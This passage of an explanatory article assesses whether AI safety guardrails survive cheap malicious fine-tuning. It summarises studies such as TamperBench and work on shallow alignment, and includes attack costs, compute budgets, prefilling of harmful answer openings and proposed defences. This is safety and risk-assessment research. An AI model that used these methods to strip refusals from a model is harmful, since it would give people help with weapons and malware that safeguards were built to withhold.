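# Can the safety guardrails of frontier AI models survive a weekend of malicious fine-tuning?

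## What guardrails are, and what a weekend of fine-tuning buys

The guardrails of an AI model are the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things such as making a nerve agent or writing malware, and usually add filters and monitoring. Malicious fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to undo those measures, or to teach the model something dangerous that it could not do before. Whether guardrails can survive it matters because refusals that anyone can train away protect only against people who do not try to remove them.

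Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at most make this difficult. If they are right, the question is how difficult. A weekend's work on one rented machine is a reasonable test because a student with a credit card can afford it. A guardrail that fails this test would do little to stop anyone with a serious purpose.

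A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this phase. The resulting model can continue a text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or of declining some of them. Developers add those habits afterwards, in post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training that Meta ran on Llama 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In each round, the model first learned to imitate sample answers and then shifted towards the kind of answer rated better in a set of comparisons. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches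 the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

Fine-tuning by an outsider uses the same process. Someone takes the finished weights, supplies a comparatively small set of examples, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples. The process works equally well whether the examples show refusal or compliance.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original tables of weights and, for each one, trains a pair of much thinner tables whose product it adds to the original. The numbers being trained are often less than 1% of the total. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a study of 21 open-weight models under a common set of attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list LoRA among the methods that have made tampering accessible. They use "tampering" broadly,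 for any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its guardrails.

### Inside the weights and around them

Two kinds of guardrail depend on a model's weights: trained refusal and missing knowledge. A model may know everything it needs to answer a dangerous question and still decline, because safety training made declining the more likely response. To keep a model from having the knowledge at all, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data (data filtering) or try to train the knowledge out of a finished model (unlearning). An attacker can overcome refusal by changing what the model tends to do with what it knows. If the model truly lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find material to teach it.

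The other guardrails are outside the model. A provider places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Separate filters screen requests and answers. The provider can also check who its customers are, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and close them. All of this depends on the provider running the model. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Even that may overstate the effort, since a user who runs a private copy need never install them.

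When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses the chance to correct a mistake along with the outer guardrails. After an April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads of the model a month.

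### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it in private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compares eight developers as of November 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models, meaning their most capable ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of less capable models only. Anthropic was the only developer listed with no release. The comparison lists all seven developers that had released weights as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

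This affects capable models too. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so a capability that worries developers of closed models this year is likely to be available in a downloadable model next year.

A customer of a provider's fine-tuning service is in a weaker position, because the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model and serves it. The provider can also inspect the examples and keep its filters around the finished model. In November 2025 Google sold this service for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time, and OpenAI sold it for the GPT-4.1 family. Anthropic offered it only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) nonetheless argues that such services bring the risk of closed models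 closer to that of open ones. Researchers compromised the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public service for less than $0.20.

The last possibility is that someone steals the weights of a closed model. The thief would then be in roughly the same position as someone who downloads an open one, with the trained refusal still in place but the provider's filters and monitoring gone. Future of Life Institute marks the frontier weights of five of the eight developers as protected. How well that protection would withstand a determined intruder depends on computer security rather than safety training. But a thief would also face the difficulties of running a very large model.

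### Removing refusal and adding a skill

Malicious fine-tuning can have two aims, which people tend to confuse. One is to remove refusals, which gives the attacker access to what the model can already do. How bad that is depends on the model, since a small one without guardrails may answer any request but provide little useful information. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that among Llama 3 models, the dangerous capabilities left after safeguards are removed increase with model size.

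Adding a skill is harder, and the best evidence of how hard comes from OpenAI, the developer of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt, before gpt-oss was released, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing allowed, and on hacking puzzles like those used in security competitions. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's internal rules treat a capability as seriously dangerous. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and stresses that the attempt used the company's own training software.

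OpenAI was evaluating its own release, so its result calls for some caution. Still, if OpenAI's specialists could not push gpt-oss-120b past the threshold for dangerous capability, an amateur with one machine probably cannot do it in a weekend. The experiment does not show that the same holds for later open models, which start closer to the threshold and need less fine-tuning to cross it. Nor does it show that refusals survive fine-tuning, since an attacker can remove them without teaching the model anything new.

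### The weekend budget

How much training can an attacker do in a 48-hour weekend on one rented machine with eight data-centre processors?

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction; the other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this figure with a correction for long texts. So, to a good approximation:

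operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

On the supply side, take the H100, an Nvidia processor that many developers have used for training. Its peak, according to the hardware table in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, is 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Nobody reaches the peak. Meta sustained 38 to 43% of it while training Llama 3, so 4 × 10^14 operations a second is a fair figure for competent work. An amateur's code may well be slower, although a single machine at least avoids the traffic between machines that holds back a large cluster. There are 172,800 seconds in 48 hours, which gives:

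8 × 4 × 10^14 × 172,800 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 operations

For scale, *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling AI hardware, applies the same rule to the pretraining of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and gets about 5.9 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Two days on one machine provides about a thousandth of that, which is too little to build a frontier model.

Fine-tuning needs far less. Dividing the total by six times the parameter count gives a little over 11 billion training tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.3 billion for one with 70 billion. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain half a million tokens. In theory, the budget allows about 23,000 passes over such a set with the smaller model and about 2,600 with the larger, so an attacker can divide it among many attempts and keep the best.

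Renting the hardware is also inexpensive. The cloud company Nebius lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour in its *AI Cloud pricing*, so a weekend on eight of them, or 384 processor-hours, costs $1,728 before tax. Nebius raised that rate from $3.85 on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Other providers charge less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised rate in mid-October at $3.53 and the index of actual transactions at $2.74, and at that lower rate the weekend would cost about $1,050. H100 rents have been rising, which is unusual for computing, but the increase hardly changes who can afford a weekend. They rose by 35% between January and the autumn, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock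 Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Memory is the first obstacle to fine-tuning large models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the machine's eight have 640. Storing a weight at 16-bit precision takes two bytes. Training all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the processors must also hold a correction for each weight and the running averages that the algorithm uses to set the size of its steps.

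| Parameters | Tokens in a weekend | Memory for the weights alone | Memory to train every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11.5 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.3 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 1 trillion | 92 million | 2,000 GB | 16,000 GB |

At 8 billion parameters, everything needed for full training fits in the machine's memory. At 70 billion, the weights fit comfortably but full training does not. LoRA makes training fit because it needs corrections and averages only for the thin tables it adds. It saves much less arithmetic than memory, because each token still has to pass through the whole model. At a trillion parameters, the weights alone need three times the machine's memory. Eight newer B100 processors, with 192 gigabytes each, hold 1,536 gigabytes, which is still too little. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the shortfall further, usually with some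 loss of quality.

The available compute would still be enough for more than 180 passes over the same thousand examples. It may be enough for many more, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them at a time. The amount of computation depends on the 22 billion, but the machine has to hold all 235 billion in memory.

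An attacker with a trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s to hold the weights at 16-bit precision, which in practice means four machines, and needs to know how to split a model across them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an extreme case of this work. Meta divided the training in four different ways at once, wrote a tool to predict whether each layout would overflow the processors' memory, and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. *MLSYSIM*, which reconstructs the layout for the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, finds that memory is the deciding constraint there too, because the model has to be cut into at least 16 successive stages before each processor's share fits. Using four machines for a weekend is a far smaller job than using Meta's 16,000 processors, but it still takes different skills from running somebody else's script on one machine. This is a real obstacle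 for an individual amateur, but it does less to limit misuse overall, because one person who overcomes it can post the result for everyone else.

### Harmfulness and utility

An experiment on tampering has to measure two things. The first is how much the model helps with harmful requests after the tampering. Hossain and colleagues give each model the same set of harmful requests, and an automatic grader gives each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. This score is more informative than a count of refusals because a flat refusal scores 0, but a vague or useless answer also scores low, even if the model agreed to help.

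It does not isolate the guardrail, though. Before any tampering, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.31, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues think the pretrained version scored lower because it was bad at following instructions, not because it was more scrupulous. A convincing but wrong answer can also score well, because the grader judges only the text and nobody tests the recipe in a laboratory.

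The other measurement is utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues use 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and count a model as successfully tampered with only if it loses no more than 10% of its original score. When they dropped this condition and looked only for the attack that produced the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B scored as very harmful, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will agree to any request but probably can't help with much. Tests of defences need the same measurement, because a defence can appear to work by making the model too incapable to be misused.

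MMLU-Pro is a narrow test of usefulness, but it seems to be a reasonable proxy for others. In 79 to 89% of the cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too. The harmfulness score correlates less closely with three other safety tests, at 0.54 to 0.71, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The highest harmfulness scores also depend on the 10% utility limit. They rose again when Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models, so a harmfulness score is hard to interpret without its utility limit.

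## Experiments that fine-tune safety training away

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that cost less than $0.20 dates from 2023, when researchers began to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested that model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Both are long out of date, but later experiments follow much the same plan. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the main result was the share that got the worst grade.

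Fine-tuning on ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. Llama 2 reached 80.3% after fifty examples, and another fifty made no difference. The training examples and the test requests did not overlap, so ten examples had changed how the models treated harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues point out that developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train models to refuse such requests.

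They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though much less.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) to five (0.6%). When they added requests about copyright, which the training examples didn't cover, the refusal rate was 1.9%. The model's scores on two tests of general ability each rose by a point, so those tests showed no loss of ability. Lermen and colleagues did not release the modified weights.

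The following year, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing Llama 3's safety training on a single processor took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. The weekend budget of 384 processor-hours is enough to run the 45-minute job about 500 times.

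### TamperBench

These early papers cover only a few models, and each uses its own test requests and scoring method, so it's hard to tell from them whether one model resists fine-tuning better than another, or whether an untested model would have withstood it. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to make such comparisons possible. They subjected 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering. Meta gave its Llama models substantial safety training, but Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Mistral have not disclosed how they trained theirs. Five of the 21 are versions of a Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences, most of which had little effect.

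Six of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless ones. The ninth interferes with the model's internal activity while it is answering, without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning a model requires choosing settings, such as how long to train and how far each step should move the weights. Bad settings can make an attack fail even when the guardrail is weak, so a fragile model looks durable. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning, using a search algorithm that picked new settings based on earlier results. With 21 models and eight kinds of fine-tuning, they ran 6,720 trials in total. From each group of 40, they discarded every trial that exceeded their 10% limit on lost utility, then reported the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score.

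This test is demanding but not unrealistic, because an attacker who has the weights can try as often as the hardware allows, unobserved. The fine-tuning sets held 1,350 examples each. Even if every example were 2,000 tokens long, the weekend budget would allow over 4,000 passes through one set with an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 100 passes for each of 40 trials.

None of the 21 models withstood all nine kinds of tampering. Each had a worst-case harmfulness score (its highest across the nine kinds) above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, and average scores over the malicious kinds of tampering were between 0.82 and 0.85. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama 3 that Meta trained to follow instructions, still refused about a tenth of harmful requests on average after malicious tampering.

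The choice of attack made little difference. Averaged over all 21 models, plain fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82 when it adjusted every weight and 0.81 with LoRA. Three variants of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76, and multilingual fine-tuning scored 0.76. The strongest variant of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but on average it beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.02 or 0.03, so an attacker who doesn't know the research literature is at little disadvantage.

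Interfering with internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This result is less certain than the others because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run and Hossain and colleagues did not search for better settings.

The exact scores depend on the grader. The main results come from a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric. Hossain and colleagues also graded the answers with a smaller model built for grading, which gave lower scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over malicious tampering was 0.76 instead of 0.85. The main patterns held with both graders, so 0.74 is best read as "high on this scale" and not as a probability of harm.

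### Harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to handle their company's documents or write in a certain style. They may weaken its refusals without meaning to.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The first collection raised the share of answers with the worst grade for harmfulness from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The second had a slightly smaller effect on both. Training Llama 2 to discuss images raised its share from zero to 18.8%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more consistently than other kinds. Mixing in examples of refusal helped only partly. After training on the first collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 19.7% with 500 of these examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so the benefit had apparently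 levelled off while the share was still well above the original 5.5%.

TamperBench confirms the effect on newer models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on book passages that contained no harmful material produced an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious tampering.

The 0.35 overstates what usually happens by accident, though. Hossain and colleagues ran the same 40-trial search for harmless data as for harmful data, and each time reported the trial that made the model most harmful. A company that tries several versions of a customer-service bot will choose the one that serves customers best. The figure is closer to a measure of how much an attacker could achieve if every training example had to look innocent. The results of Qi and colleagues are a better guide to accidents, because their main comparison used standard settings and one pass through each dataset.

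*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-meaning developer who accidentally erodes a model's safety training may publish the fine-tuned model or offer it as an online service. Someone with worse intentions can then use it without doing any tampering.

### Pretrained and post-trained versions

If safety training gave a model some durability, the post-trained version should be harder to tamper with than the pretrained version it came from. Hossain and colleagues had both versions of several models, so they could compare them. The table gives the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering, as rated by the smaller grader.

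| Model | Pretrained version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training is associated with somewhat lower scores in the Qwen3 family but higher scores in the Llama 3 family. The main grader's scores show the same reversal.

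The components of the harmfulness score explain some of the pattern. After tampering, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for the pretrained version, and its answers were a little vaguer. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 11% for the post-trained version and 10% for the pretrained one.

With Llama 3, the difference comes mainly from the quality of the answers. The two 8-billion-parameter versions refused equally often after tampering, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues read a small sample of the outputs and found that the pretrained Llama models often continued the text of a question instead of answering it, and sometimes still did this after tampering. Post-training had taught the other versions to answer questions properly, and the attacker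 removed their refusals without losing that ability.

It is unclear why Qwen3 doesn't show the same pattern, and it may stay unclear because so little is known about Alibaba's training. The contrast is weak evidence, because at 8 billion parameters, the largest size in the table, post-training lowers the score by 0.03 in one family and raises it by 0.03 in the other. The ordinary safety training that Meta and Alibaba gave these models seems to add almost no durability.

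Small size can similarly make a model look safer than it is. After malicious tampering, the smallest pretrained Qwen3 scored 0.76 on the main grader, and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84. The small model looks safer because it writes worse answers, but the two refused at about the same rate, 12% and 10%.

The same caution applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a comparison of six models, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreak-tuning lowered refusal rates by 62.3% in ordinary instruction-following models but by 45.3% in reasoning models. The reasoning models had refused less often to begin with, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

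### Whether a tampered model is useful

A high harmfulness score would mean little if tampering ruined the model, as it did with Qwen3-8B when Hossain and colleagues lifted the 10% cap on lost utility. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell to 18%, not far above the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten answers. With the cap, the score had to stay above roughly 53%.

The cap also strengthens the main result, because the models that scored above 0.74 kept at least nine-tenths of their exam performance. Hossain and colleagues could not have inferred this from the harmfulness scores alone, because changes in exam performance and harmfulness were only loosely correlated (−0.39) in a sample of 48 pairings of model and attack.

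However, a steady exam score doesn't guarantee that a model's other abilities are intact, even though a drop in the score usually comes with a drop in those abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models and then asked them harmless trivia questions that required a written answer. A separate language model typically rated the answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning, although the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions had barely changed. So fine-tuning probably lowers the quality of an attacker's model in ways that may not show up on an exam like MMLU-Pro. The loss was smaller for larger models, which are the ones worth attacking.

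Their paper also deals with the harder problem of answers that are convincing but wrong. To find out how often a tampered model gives correct help with, say, a biological weapon, researchers would need a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such set, and publishing one would be dangerous. Instead, they measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests and what share of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology it answered correctly, then multiplied the two rates. A model that complied with 90% of requests and answered 80% of the questions correctly would score 0.72.

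Fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples removed the models' safeguards. Most of the original models had complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed after fine-tuning but rose with model size, from about 55% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. The score combining compliance and accuracy was below 0.05 for most of the original models regardless of size, but it increased with size after tampering. A developer who tests its models only with their safeguards in place would therefore not see that the larger ones are more dangerous once those safeguards are removed.

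Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions as on the harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that it may be less accurate, in which case their score is too high. Some evidence also suggests that removing refusals does not reliably make a model better at causing harm. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* compares how well original and tampered models attack other language models. One version of Qwen3-4B scored 25 to 39% lower after fine-tuning. Another version did worse on one measure and better on two.

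TamperBench measures safety more narrowly than a developer would. It tests whether a model refuses harmful requests from a standard list, but not whether it deceives its users or how well it responds to someone in distress. Hossain and colleagues also left out models whose developers had tried to keep them from gaining dangerous knowledge. The results therefore can't show whether fine-tuning damages those other protections more or less than it damages refusal.

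### Larger models

The most serious limit of TamperBench is that its models are small. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good home computer, and people who worry about AI and weapons are worried about larger ones. The evidence so far suggests that larger models do not resist tampering any better, even though developers put more work into them.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports results for undefended models as a comparison. After harmful fine-tuning, a Google model with 2 billion parameters complied with more than 70% of harmful requests on three different tests. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did just as badly, although it was more capable to begin with. These figures are in line with those from other studies, even though people proposing a defence have some interest in making undefended models look bad.

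Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples, with 30 trials for each attack. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for its smaller version. With the strongest variant of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. The tests covered only two larger models, which may score higher simply because they write better answers. But they gave no evidence that a larger model's refusals are harder to remove.

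Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on eight H100 processors, the same machine as in the weekend budget. They used a copy with weights stored at half the usual precision, which took up about 405 of the machine's 640 gigabytes of memory. They had to write extra code because their published toolkit cannot handle a model that large. As with the other models in the family, compliance rose sharply and knowledge was unaffected.

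Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in 2025 to search for dangerous skills, so that work gives little idea of how many examples it takes to remove the model's refusals. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) directly edited the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a large model from 2026, instead of fine-tuning it. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, they report that this lowered its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected loss of ability.

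That preprint comes from a company, covers a single model, and doesn't measure the effects of fine-tuning, but it makes it hard to believe that newer and larger models have acquired durable refusals on their own. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, and its developer released the weights at 8-bit precision, so they take up about 320 gigabytes, half the memory of the weekend machine.

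## Why a small amount of fine-tuning is enough

Developers use thousands of examples or more to teach a model to refuse, yet fine-tuning on ten can undo much of the effect. The explanation with the most direct evidence is about which part of an answer safety training affects.

### The first few words of an answer

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" will probably continue as help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow alignment and argues that current models suffer from it. The paper uses the same 330 harmful requests as the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5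 Turbo and Llama 2, which Qi also led.

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then tested its pretrained version, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained version of Gemma, a Google model of similar size, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to supply the start.

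To see whether that is what safety training does, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained ("aligned") and pretrained ("base") versions at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(k) = Σ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before token k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. D(k) is zero where the two versions make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D(k) was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer, so safety training had changed the models' predictions comparatively little after those first tokens.

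The chance that a model gives a whole harmful answer is the chance of the answer's first token multiplied by the chance of the rest given that token. If safety training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is one. Training also does little to lower the second factor. The sample answers that people write for training don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. And when a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon opens with a refusal nearly every time, so there are few harmful continuations to penalise.

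Anyone who runs a private copy of a model can exploit this without any training by writing the start of the answer themselves. Llama 2 gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it was given the first 40.

Fine-tuning makes its largest corrections where the model's predictions are furthest from the training examples. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, so training on harmful examples produces large corrections there, and refusal depends on those opening words. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer. The share of test requests that got harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

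### Two attempts to make refusal deeper

If shallowness is the problem, a model that can still refuse halfway through a harmful answer should be harder to break. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which, half the time, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. As intended, the model then differed more from the base model at later positions in its answers. When an attacker started the answer with five harmful tokens, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

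The retrained model held up less well against fine-tuning. It lost less of its safety than before when the new data were harmless, but harmful examples still broke it, though often with a somewhat lower success rate. This suggests that shallowness is only part of the reason fine-tuning works so quickly, because otherwise deepening the refusal should have helped more.

The other remedy constrains the fine-tuning itself. Qi and colleagues multiplied the correction for each token by a weight:

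w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = log p_aligned − log p_tuned

The two probabilities are the ones the original and fine-tuned models assign to the token in the training example, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, Δ is 0 and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. As the fine-tuned model becomes more likely to produce the token, w shrinks at a rate determined by the constant β, which is set to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after the fifth. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, w is about 0.02 if it is the third token but still about 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

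This penalty cut the success rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. The models still learned ordinary tasks almost as well. The largest drop was in school mathematics, where Llama 2's accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. This is good evidence that the first few tokens matter, but the penalty is a defence only for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights chooses the training method and will leave the penalty out.

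Developers can probably make refusal deeper than it was in 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged safety training and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression over the whole answer was about three times as large as with a standard method, and the average between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The paper links this depth to resistance to harmful openings, which is also where the recovery examples did best. Harmful openings are a weaker test than fine-tuning.

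### A narrow basis inside the network

Refusal can depend on a small part of the network even when it extends through a whole answer. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wei and colleagues that disabling a small number of a model's neurons, or making a simple LoRA-style change to its weights, can break its safety training. If refusal depends on so few components, fine-tuning has to change only a little to remove it. That would also explain how direct edits to the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash could remove most of its refusals with no detected loss of ability.

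A model's knowledge of what is harmful seems to be more robust than its habit of refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The model's internal activity at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer went on. Activity at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. So a model well into a harmful answer may still clearly represent it as harmful internally, without this affecting what it writes. If so, an attacker only has to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which should take less training than making the model unable to recognize harm.

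### Pretraining outweighs safety training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation, based on dataset sizes. It treats a language model as a way to compress text. A model that predicts text well can store it compactly, because a token it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, while a token it gives a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Training a model of limited size on several datasets is then like compressing them all into a limited space, and the largest dataset gets most of that space.

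Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a still smaller set that someone adds later. The main result concerns γ, a normalised measure of how well the model compresses each dataset:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The vertical bars stand for the size of a dataset, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". As the new data grow, the model's fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues also put the relation in a simpler form, in which ΔD_KL is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and dataset i:

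|D₁| × ΔD_KL,₁ ≈ |D₂| × ΔD_KL,₂

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares a fine-tuned model to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. By this analogy, if the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, further fine-tuning moves the model about 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

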